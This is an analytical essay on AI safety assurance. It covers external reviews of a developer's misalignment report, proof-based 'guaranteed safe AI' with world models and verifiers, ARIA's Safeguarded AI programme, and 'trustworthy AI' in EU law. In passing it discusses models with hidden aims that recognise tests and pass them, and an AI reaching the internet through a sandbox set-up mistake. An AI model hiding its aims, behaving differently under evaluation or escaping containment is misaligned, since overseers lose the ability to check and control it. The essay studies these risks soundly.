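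The value of such reviews depends on their terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the August report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although it removed nothing. Two weeks later, METR published a review of automated research, for which Anthropic provided extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. These terms were considerably better, but METR still reviews by invitation and, unlike the offshore regulator, cannot stop anything.

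Bloomfield and Rushby's reply therefore works fairly well for defeaters that a person can find by looking, such as a filter that nobody switched on or a batch of transcripts that nobody read, provided that someone other than the developer also looks. It works less well for hidden aims, where the obvious defeater is that the model recognised the tests. The developer would have to rule this out with further tests or with probes that nobody has tried on a naturally occurring example. Until the developer can do so, the only honest option under the rules for defeaters is to state in the safety case that this doubt remains open.

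## Proposals to prove general AI systems safe

A developer that cannot rule out hidden aims in a model could instead check each action before it takes effect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), by seventeen researchers including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes doing this with mathematical proof. It argues that makers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Critics reply that proof works for software but not for viruses or societies. AI has since become far better at writing proofs, but that resolves only part of the disagreement.

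### A model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that proves that an output will have only acceptable effects according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability of a violation. An output takes effect only if the verifier approves it, so nobody has to understand the AI that produced it.

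Most proofs about neural networks have no world model. They cover only how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, such as a rule that a collision-avoidance network must advise a turn for certain inputs. Bak and Tran added equations for how aircraft move, which served as a small world model and let them ask whether aircraft would collide.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each part by how much safety it would bring if it worked.

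| Part | Lowest grade | An intermediate grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything people might want, in every context |
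| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated tests that search for failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

For a strong guarantee, they want a verifier that at least calculates how much it has left unchecked. They don't think tests can provide such a guarantee. By their account, testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. But bridge engineers do not prove that a bridge will stand. They calculate the loads and add a wide margin because they don't fully trust the calculation.

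A guarantee of this kind is only as good as its world model. Suppose the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a system proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, this comes to 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000. To reach 99 per cent over 10,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a million. By the 3/n rule, establishing that from observation alone would take about 3 million steps without an error. The developer therefore still needs a great deal of evidence, though now about the world model. An attacker makes matters worse by looking for situations where the model is wrong.

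### A machine that must never make a pathogen

A DNA synthesiser builds strands of DNA from a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Suppose a laboratory lets an AI system send orders to one, on condition that the machine never makes a dangerous pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss two very different versions of this condition. One of their modest, near-term projects is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A much more ambitious one is an AI that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit.

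| What someone would have to know | To refuse everything on a list | To refuse everything dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| For the world model | How the machine turns an order into a strand, and how often it gets a letter wrong | Also what any strand could do in a human body, and what people might do with it |
| For the specification | Which sequences belong on the list, and what counts as a match | What counts as danger, and how much risk is acceptable |
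| For the verifier | How to prove that a short filter program is correct | How to bound the risk of a sequence that nobody has ever made |

For the list, the specification might require the machine to refuse any order that shares a run of 50 letters with a listed genome. An order of 1,000 letters contains 951 such runs, and the filter checks each in turn against the list. The proof shows that, at every step, none of the runs checked so far is on the list. This is true at the start, when the filter has checked nothing, and remains true each time the filter moves on, because it stops at the first match. So if the filter reaches the end, the order contains no listed run. The prover must also show that the program cannot start the machine's pumps until the filter has finished. The proof then covers every order, whoever or whatever placed it, so the AI's aims don't matter. Language models can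 already write proofs much harder than this one.

However, the proof covers only the order, not the strand that people care about. The chemistry sometimes attaches a wrong letter, so engineers have to measure how often this happens and make the filter also refuse near matches. They also have to make sure that nobody can replace the software or run the pumps without it. Dalrymple and colleagues want tamper-proof hardware because, they note, attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses. These problems are difficult, but engineers know how to approach them. A worse limitation is that the list would not include a newly designed virus.

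A machine that refuses everything dangerous needs a world model that covers such a virus. The model would have to predict which proteins a sequence produces, what they do inside a cell, whether the result can infect people and spread, and whether the immune system would stop it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells that cannot be deduced from physics.

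Writing the specification is also difficult. A weakened live virus can be a good vaccine for most people and a serious danger to those with damaged immune systems, so someone has to decide whose risk counts and how much is tolerable. Dalrymple and colleagues would like society to set such limits by collective deliberation. Their specification also requires the machine to accept useful sequences. Otherwise, a machine that refused every order would satisfy the specification, just as a sorting routine that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only that the output be in order.

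The verifier could check each order as it arrived and refuse any for which it found no proof, rather than consider all of the roughly 10⁶⁰² possible sequences of 1,000 letters in advance. But a strand's effects depend partly on how the customer uses it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour by listing everything a person might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case. For a synthesiser, this means assuming that any customer might use a strand in the most harmful way possible, and very little biological research would pass.

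### "The only path"

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had already made the stronger claim, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean AI that will eventually surpass the best humans in every field. Their main argument is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is also reliable and takes little computation, so people could accept one from an AI they do not trust.

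They want to build the checks into hardware throughout the economy. Chips would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance with agreed rules, and drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without a proof of safety. A terrorist with a design for a virus would then have to get past a check at every stage. They expect that programs carrying these proofs will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover useful methods, and other tools would turn them into ordinary code with a proof.

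The claim that only proof can guarantee control is true almost by definition if "guaranteed" means "proved". Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that people need such a guarantee because hostile AGIs will very probably find a weakness where no proof of safety exists. That may be right, but a proof does not remove every weakness. The attack on lean-zip, the verified compression program, succeeded through supporting software that the proof assumed to be correct. A safety proof that relied on a world model of human biology would leave an AGI far more possible mistakes to exploit.

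### No rulebook for cells

In a detailed 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete set of rules for biology, let alone for society. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a cell covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

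Even a simulation with perfect rules needs data about its starting state. Dickson thinks Dalrymple and colleagues were wrong to leave this to a footnote, because collecting such data is often the most expensive part of building a model. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes, and people would have to correct the errors in the map.

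Dickson also points out that nobody has produced such a proof for any machine in use, although one would be worth a lot of money. The software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 had formal guarantees against certain bugs, but no guarantee that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

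Hatfield-Dodds (2024) reaches similar conclusions from inside the field in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a program that tests software against general properties, and likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim. Hatfield-Dodds argues that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because the developer must now convince everyone that the world model matches the world, and that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving DNA safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

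Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that ordinary code can compete with neural networks at what they do best. Restricting AI to giving advice would not help either, because a user could repeatedly ask for the best next action and have a robot carry it out.

A sound guarantee does not require a complete simulation. Engineers do not simulate every atom in a bridge, because a rough model with a cautious margin can be enough. But a margin helps only if small changes have small effects. In biology, a small change to a sequence can have a large effect or none, so nobody knows how wide the margin should be. The synthesiser with a list avoids this problem because it needs no model of the human body.

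Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint about complexity, arguing that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then the world must be predictable enough to model. This is not very convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a proof has to cover every plan. Their better argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down where others can object to them.

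### Omohundro's answers and the proofs of 2026

Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's points but drew different conclusions. He argued that although formal methods may be rare today, the threat from AI and AI's ability to write proofs are both growing quickly. He expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a doctorate by 2026, and expected this to make verified systems quick and cheap to build. He thought people should design new systems so that proofs about them are possible, starting with infrastructure such as software, cryptography and the chips that run AI, rather than try to verify existing systems.

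The prediction about theorem-proving has been very accurate, as the proofs about software libraries and Signal showed. For software, expense is no longer a good reason to doubt that proofs will become routine.

The advice to design for proof has also gained some support, because Claude had to repair some of the libraries before it could prove anything about them. An older project also weakens Dickson's argument from precedent. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, recalls that a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA built verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter, which expert attackers failed to break. The proof covered a component of a physical machine and was supported by a physical test, but it did not show that the helicopter would fly safely.

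The proofs of 2026 do not resolve the objections about rules and data. They rely on models of processors, which engineers design and manufacture to fit a written description, but nobody designed human cells that way. Omohundro replies that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has models based on them. But researchers who model even water rely on approximations that they chose with the help of experiments, and an AI that proves theorems a thousand times faster would still have to wait for those experiments.

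It is also easier to prove that a program resists attack than that it harms nothing else, because the second proof must cover everything the program might affect and not just its own behaviour. GE's engineers met this problem when they tried to establish innocuity for a runway system.

### What undecidability rules out

A more general objection is that computer scientists have already proved the project impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The same is true of safety. For any program P that has nothing to do with DNA, one can write a program Q that runs P and, if P stops, orders a listed pathogen. Q is safe exactly when P never stops, so a checker that could judge the safety of every program could also decide whether P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result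 to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do.

These theorems rule out a procedure that gives the right verdict on every program, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program, especially one designed to be verified. If the laboratory puts its filter between Q and the synthesiser's pumps, the machine will never build a listed sequence, whatever P does. The proof is the same short one as before and does not depend on whether P stops.

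The theorems mean that somebody has to supply a proof. *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* (2025) therefore describes verification as a search for a proof that a checker will accept, which is the kind of task AI has become good at. A verifier that rejects every program without a proof will reject some safe ones, which makes the system less useful but no less safe. Omohundro similarly answers that people need to verify only the programs they design to be verified, not programs in general.

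Undecidability is a lesser obstacle for neural networks. A single run involves a fixed number of calculations, so a verifier could in principle settle any precise question about it. The main obstacles in practice are that the network is too large and the question has no precise form.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that even if somebody built a safe advanced AI, nobody could prove it was safe. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the conditions where today's machines operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. Goertzel also worries that a provably safe design might need an unworkable amount of computing power, a concern that is harder to dismiss.

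### A theorem about honest machines

In 2025 Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan published a proof that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability.

For example, suppose a system A answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" when asked whether a program stops. A programmer writes a program G that queries A about whether G itself will stop. If A answers "yes", G runs for ever. If A gives any other answer, G stops. Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so if A never makes a false claim, it must answer "don't know", and G then stops. A person who trusts A can work this out and correctly say that G stops, which A could not do, so A is not an AGI.

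The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. Under them, a system that outperforms people at everything else lacks human-level ability if it fails one contrived question. By the same standard, no mathematician whom others trust to be truthful has human-level ability. If G put its question to a truthful mathematician instead of A, the mathematician could not correctly answer "yes" or "no" either, while a colleague looking on could.

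Safety in this sense also has little to do with harm. A synthesiser that returns "don't know" and rejects the order meets the laboratory's needs. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their definitions are strict and that real systems could rely on more practical ones. Their theorem does not rule out proving that a particular AI system cannot take a particular dangerous action.

### ARIA changes course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test guaranteed safe AI in practice. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks its outputs. In April 2025, the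 University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would develop such mathematical guarantees for safety-critical sectors.

Seven months later ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon gain most of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth funding. The £18 million set aside for the cancelled part went to software tools for writing and checking formal models, specifications and proofs.

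ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems and moved the money for applications mainly to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director. In ARIA's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that rapid progress had disproved the assumption that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. Gatekeepers do not protect against openly available AI that people run without them.

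By December 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects aim to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use, and they range from containing AI agents to securing code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has invited more teams to apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and independent attackers test what they produce.

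The results ARIA has described so far are mostly groundwork, and none of them guarantees anything about a general AI system in use. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many mathematical studies of how to describe uncertain systems and state requirements about them. Several are finished, and one still running at Oxford is about certifying AI agents that act in the world. In more practical work, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

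The programme now mainly uses AI to prove things about other software, where a specification is easier to write. ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, and the change of course does not show that the guarantees first proposed are impossible. Ammann lists physical systems such as energy grids and medical devices as later targets. She also leaves open how much the work still depends on AI models being reliable and well aligned, which the original proposal was meant to make less important.

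### Frontier models since the Singapore Consensus

In May 2025 an international group of researchers published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It listed verification methods with strong guarantees among the subjects needing more research, and did not present them as a way to certify the frontier systems of the time.

Verifiers still prove only narrow properties of networks much smaller than frontier models. Nobody has a formal specification for a frontier model, or a world model that covers everything such a model can affect.

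Proving things about the software around a model has become easier. A developer could now reasonably hope for a proof that a sandbox lets no data out except through one monitored channel. The proof would have to cover the sandbox as people actually set it up, because Claude reached the internet during security tests through a mistake in the set-up. It would also not cover what goes through the monitored channel. An agent that may send emails can do harm with an email, and the verifier would need a definition of a harmful email to prevent that.

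## “Trustworthy AI” in European policy and in standards

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission described what makes AI trustworthy, and the phrase "trustworthy AI" has since entered European law. Someone who calls a system trustworthy may mean that it meets its specification, that the specification is a good one, that the evidence is strong enough to rely on, or only that people feel confident in it. One of these claims can easily be true while the others are false.

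### Lawful, ethical and robust

The High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who was a member, counted 23 from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. He noted that only four members were philosophers. The group received more than 500 comments on its draft and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

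According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI obeys the law, respects ethical principles and values, and is robust both technically and in its social setting. The guidelines, as quoted by The IT Law Wiki, call each of these "necessary but not sufficient". They also set seven requirements.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and somebody oversees the system |
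| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong |
| Privacy and data governance | The developer protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it |
| Transparency | People know they are dealing with AI and get an explanation of its decisions that suits them |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system has no unfair bias, and disabled people can use it |
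| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits all human beings, including future generations |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and people it has harmed can obtain redress |

Most of these requirements describe desired behaviour but are far from being specifications. An engineer can check whether a system keeps a log of its decisions, but not whether it benefits future generations. The requirements can also conflict. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups equally, its maker needs to know people's ethnicity, which many would rather keep private.

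In July 2020 the group published a checklist that developers can use to assess their own systems. Going through it may well help a developer notice a problem, but a completed checklist only records what the developer thinks.

### One standard in force

The EU's AI Act of 2024 aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy AI", a phrase that the Council of the EU (2026) repeated in a text amending the act. The act does not define "trustworthy". Its preamble mentions the group's seven requirements as non-binding principles, and its binding rules apply mainly to particular kinds of system. For "high-risk" systems, which include those that employers use to choose between job applicants, Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These articles include much of the 2019 list, but none is devoted to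 the well-being of society and the environment.

These articles are still too general for an engineer to check a system against. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. European standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a system that complies with an officially listed (harmonised) standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", so if the authorities think the system breaks the law, they have to show it. In its formal request for the standards, the Commission notes that the presumption extends only to the legal requirements that a standard covers.

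The Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They then adopted an exceptional measure to save time, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft gets enough support when they put it out for comment, they can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version.

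The first of the standards, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It sets out how companies should organise and document the development and maintenance of their AI systems. There was already an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match those of the act. EN 18286 applies to the company rather than to any particular system. A company that follows it should be more likely to notice that its product is inaccurate or unfair, but the standard sets no minimum level of accuracy or fairness for the product.

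The other standards were still in development in October. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had gone out for comment in May. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from the government of Luxembourg, lists further drafts on bias, datasets, cybersecurity and other subjects. One, titled "AI trustworthiness framework", has three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. So "trustworthiness" in this title doesn't include fairness or accuracy, which were central to the expert group's meaning of the word.

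The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were missing. The amending law of 8 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July, six days before many of those rules would have applied. The rules will now apply to hiring tools and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws from 2 August 2028.

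The people who draft the standards have considerable power because they help decide what "appropriate" means in practice. A complainant asked the Commission about the mix of experts on the drafting committee and the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC. The complainant later took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency on 27 November 2026.

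Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system complies with the act and add the CE marking, which also appears on European toys and kettles. The act lets providers of hiring tools do the assessment themselves. Unlike a British offshore operator, they do not need anyone's approval, though the authorities can investigate later.

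### Five definitions

Other organisations define "trustworthy" differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics in its voluntary 2023 framework for managing AI risks. ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international technical specification from 2022, gives a one-line definition. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) proposes three conditions. Tate wrote it at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. Security engineers have long used the related word "trusted" in a special sense.

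| Source | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | Trustworthy: lawful, ethical and robust, with seven requirements | How to check most of the requirements |
| NIST | Trustworthy: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed | How much of each is enough when they conflict |
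| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Trustworthy: able to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way | Whose expectations count, and whether they are reasonable |
| Tate | Trustworthy: dependably does its job well, dependably does nothing undesirable, and the people who work with it dependably use it correctly | What counts as undesirable |
| Security engineering | Trusted: its failure could break the system's security | Whether it is likely to fail |

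Only the ISO definition includes verification, so a system that meets everyone's expectations is not trustworthy under it if nobody can check that it does. A system can be trustworthy by Tate's definition without anybody knowing it. Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to allow its use in a particular setting. He recalls that early civil engineers could often build a bridge more easily than they could work out how much weight it would carry.

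The difference matters for the two language models that both pass every test, but one of which hides a harmful aim. Tate could call the honest model trustworthy, though not assured. Under the ISO definition, neither model is trustworthy if stakeholders expect it to have no hidden aims, because nobody can verify that about either model.

In security engineering, a component is "trusted" if the system's security depends on it, even if it isn't trustworthy. Ross Anderson, who wrote a standard textbook on the subject, gave the example of an intelligence employee caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat. The employee was trusted because the agency's security depended on him, but he wasn't trustworthy. Engineers therefore try to have as few trusted components as possible. The trusted base of a mathematical proof, such as the runtime that lean-zip depended on, is called "trusted" in the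 same sense.

### A hiring tool that copies its recruiters

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications and draws up a shortlist. Its specification requires the tool to make the same decision as experienced recruiters on at least 90 per cent of applications, and never to change a decision when only the applicant's name is changed. The company tests it on 5,000 past applications for jobs in shops. The tool agrees with the recruiters on 94 per cent, and changing the names alters none of its decisions. In a sample of that size, the four-point margin is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the company can fairly say that the tool meets its specification for applications like these.

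Testing a tool against a specification cannot show whether **the specification is a good one**. Suppose that out of every 1,000 applicants, 200 had spent a year or more out of work, mostly to look after children. The recruiters shortlisted 30 per cent of the other 800 but only 15 per cent of these 200, even though people in both groups do the job equally well. A tool that copied the recruiters perfectly would score 100 per cent. A fairer tool might shortlist the same people plus another 30 of those who had taken time out, giving both groups a 30 per cent chance. It would score only 97 per cent, because it would disagree with the recruiters on 30 applicants in 1,000. The specification therefore gives a higher score to the tool that repeats the recruiters' unfairness.

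A hospital now buys the tool to shortlist nurses. The tool may work just as well there, but nobody has tried it on nurses. The evidence is strong enough to rely on for shop jobs, if the buyer only wants to copy the recruiters' decisions, but it is far too weak for nursing.

The hospital's managers have seen the CE marking and a brochure that says "trustworthy AI", and they feel confident in the tool, though the rejected applicants probably don't. Neither feeling changes how the tool works, but the managers' confidence can change what happens to applicants. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 50 good nurses, and a manager who reads the rejected applications reinstates 40 of them. If the manager stops reading them because of the marking, the number of good nurses turned away rises from 10 to 50.

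Tate's third condition covers this danger. A car that suddenly requires its driver to take over after hours of boredom cannot be trustworthy by this definition, however well it drives, because people are very bad at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention. Tate also cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary practice, they raised costs without improving detection, and some patients had worse outcomes. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, a problem that also affects tests of language models.

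Confidence can also come from things that have little to do with performance. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that its president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Tate points out that this meant nothing to regulators but might well have reassured the public. A label on an AI product could reassure buyers similarly. To measure whether the label makes people rely on the product too much, an experiment has to offer them the same product with and without the label and count how often they accept its mistakes. Asking them how much they trust the product is not enough, because a good product may deserve more trust than they gave it before.

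### Can a machine betray anyone?

Metzinger helped write the European guidelines and criticized them as soon as they came out. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and argued that good, robust AI will make an untrustworthy company more effective at behaving unethically. Metzinger was not proud of the guidelines but thought them the best in the world on the subject.

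Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, develops the philosophical objection in more detail. Someone who trusts another person to do something is confident that the person will do it, believes they can, and is vulnerable if they don't. Ryan accepts that all this can be true of people and AI, but argues that trust also requires that the other person could betray it, and that they act out of goodwill or because they recognise a commitment. For example, if a sexist employer treats women well only because he fears the law, his staff can rely on him but would be wrong to trust him. Ryan compares AI to a lift, which has no motives, so people who find it out of order may feel disappointed but not betrayed.

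Ryan also has a practical worry that calling the AI trustworthy draws attention away from the people responsible for it. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) warns of the same thing. Ryan does not object to trusting a company or its staff. An eBay user, for example, can trust the company to deal fairly with fraud while only relying on its software.

The best reply comes from Kelp and Simion's *Trustworthy AI* (2024), which holds that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations, with or without feelings or goodwill. A machine has no moral duties, but it has a function, so there are things it ought to do, just as a heart ought to pump blood. A machine can therefore be trustworthy at a stated task. Kelp and Simion use an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley to show that being trustworthy is more than being predictable. If a colleague brings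 extra sandwiches to work every day, people may come to count on the sandwiches, but they have no right to complain when there are none. A driver whose new brakes fail does have that right, even though brakes have no motives.

Critics of this account argue that if the function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching, it could perform that function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, though not at preventing conspiracy theories or doing what is morally right.

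On this answer, the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes sense, but "trustworthy" means little until someone names the task. The hiring tool is trustworthy at copying recruiters, which is not what an applicant would understand by "trustworthy AI". Ryan's practical worry still applies, although it is about how companies use the word. A lift can deserve people's reliance while its manufacturer remains fully responsible for accidents, and the same could be true of AI if the law required it.

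The argument may become harder to settle as AI systems act more independently. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that a trustworthy agent must not only behave well but also act intentionally and be able to understand the norms that apply to it, and that somebody must be accountable for what it does. Sifakis, a computer scientist known for work on verification, complains that institutions keep publishing requirements of this kind without the technical methods to check them, while technology companies use the terms "responsible AI" and "ethical AI" in their marketing.

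Metzinger raised a similar suspicion in 2019. In slides for the European Parliament, he defined "ethics-washing" as cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation, and called for binding rules. The EU later passed binding rules, which counts against the suspicion, but those for high-risk systems will not apply until more than eight years after the guidelines came out.

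### Whether to keep the word

Tate would replace vague talk of trust with a list that names each group of stakeholders, the claim it needs established, the argument and evidence for that claim, and the level of confidence the group requires. A seller wants to know that the product will be profitable, a buyer that it is worth the price, a regulator that it complies with the law, and the public that it will not harm people who never bought it.

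For the hiring tool, a statement of claim, conditions and evidence might read:

> Version 3 agreed with one retailer's recruiters on 94 per cent of 5,000 past applications for shop jobs. Changing an applicant's name did not change any decision. We have not tested the tool on other jobs.

The hospital would have learned far more from this wording than from the brochure. This wording is also much easier to disprove than the label it replaces, as is the wording Keles wants in place of "formally verified", and that would help in a dispute like the one over VIPER.

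Everything in the statement is true, but it does not mention people who took time out to look after children, and the company could write it without ever asking whether the recruiters were fair. The risk of such omissions is the best argument for keeping the phrase "trustworthy AI". In European policy it stands for a list of aims that includes fairness, privacy and redress. A company that has to answer for each aim is more likely to notice social harms that its specification leaves out, somewhat as a hazard analysis helps identify possible accidents.

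However, this depends on the list, and the word "trustworthy" alone does not identify which list applies. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, found that AI guidelines connect trustworthiness with a range of principles and differ on who is supposed to trust whom. The trust is supposed to come from the public in some guidelines and from customers in others. Some call for trust in the technology's developers, and a few discuss trust between people and machines.

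It would therefore make sense to keep "trustworthy AI" as a heading in policy documents, where it helps people remember what to ask, but not as a verdict on a product. Under each of the seven requirements, a company would state what it claims, for which uses and on what evidence, and would have to write "not examined" for anything it had not checked. If the hiring company had written that under fairness, the hospital would have known to ask about the recruiters.

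The people with the most at stake, such as a rejected nurse, are unlikely to see the company's statement and may not be able to judge whether 5,000 applications are enough. A simple label could help them if someone independent had examined the evidence before awarding it. The AI Act does not require this for hiring tools, so the CE marking will show only that the company has judged its own product to comply.
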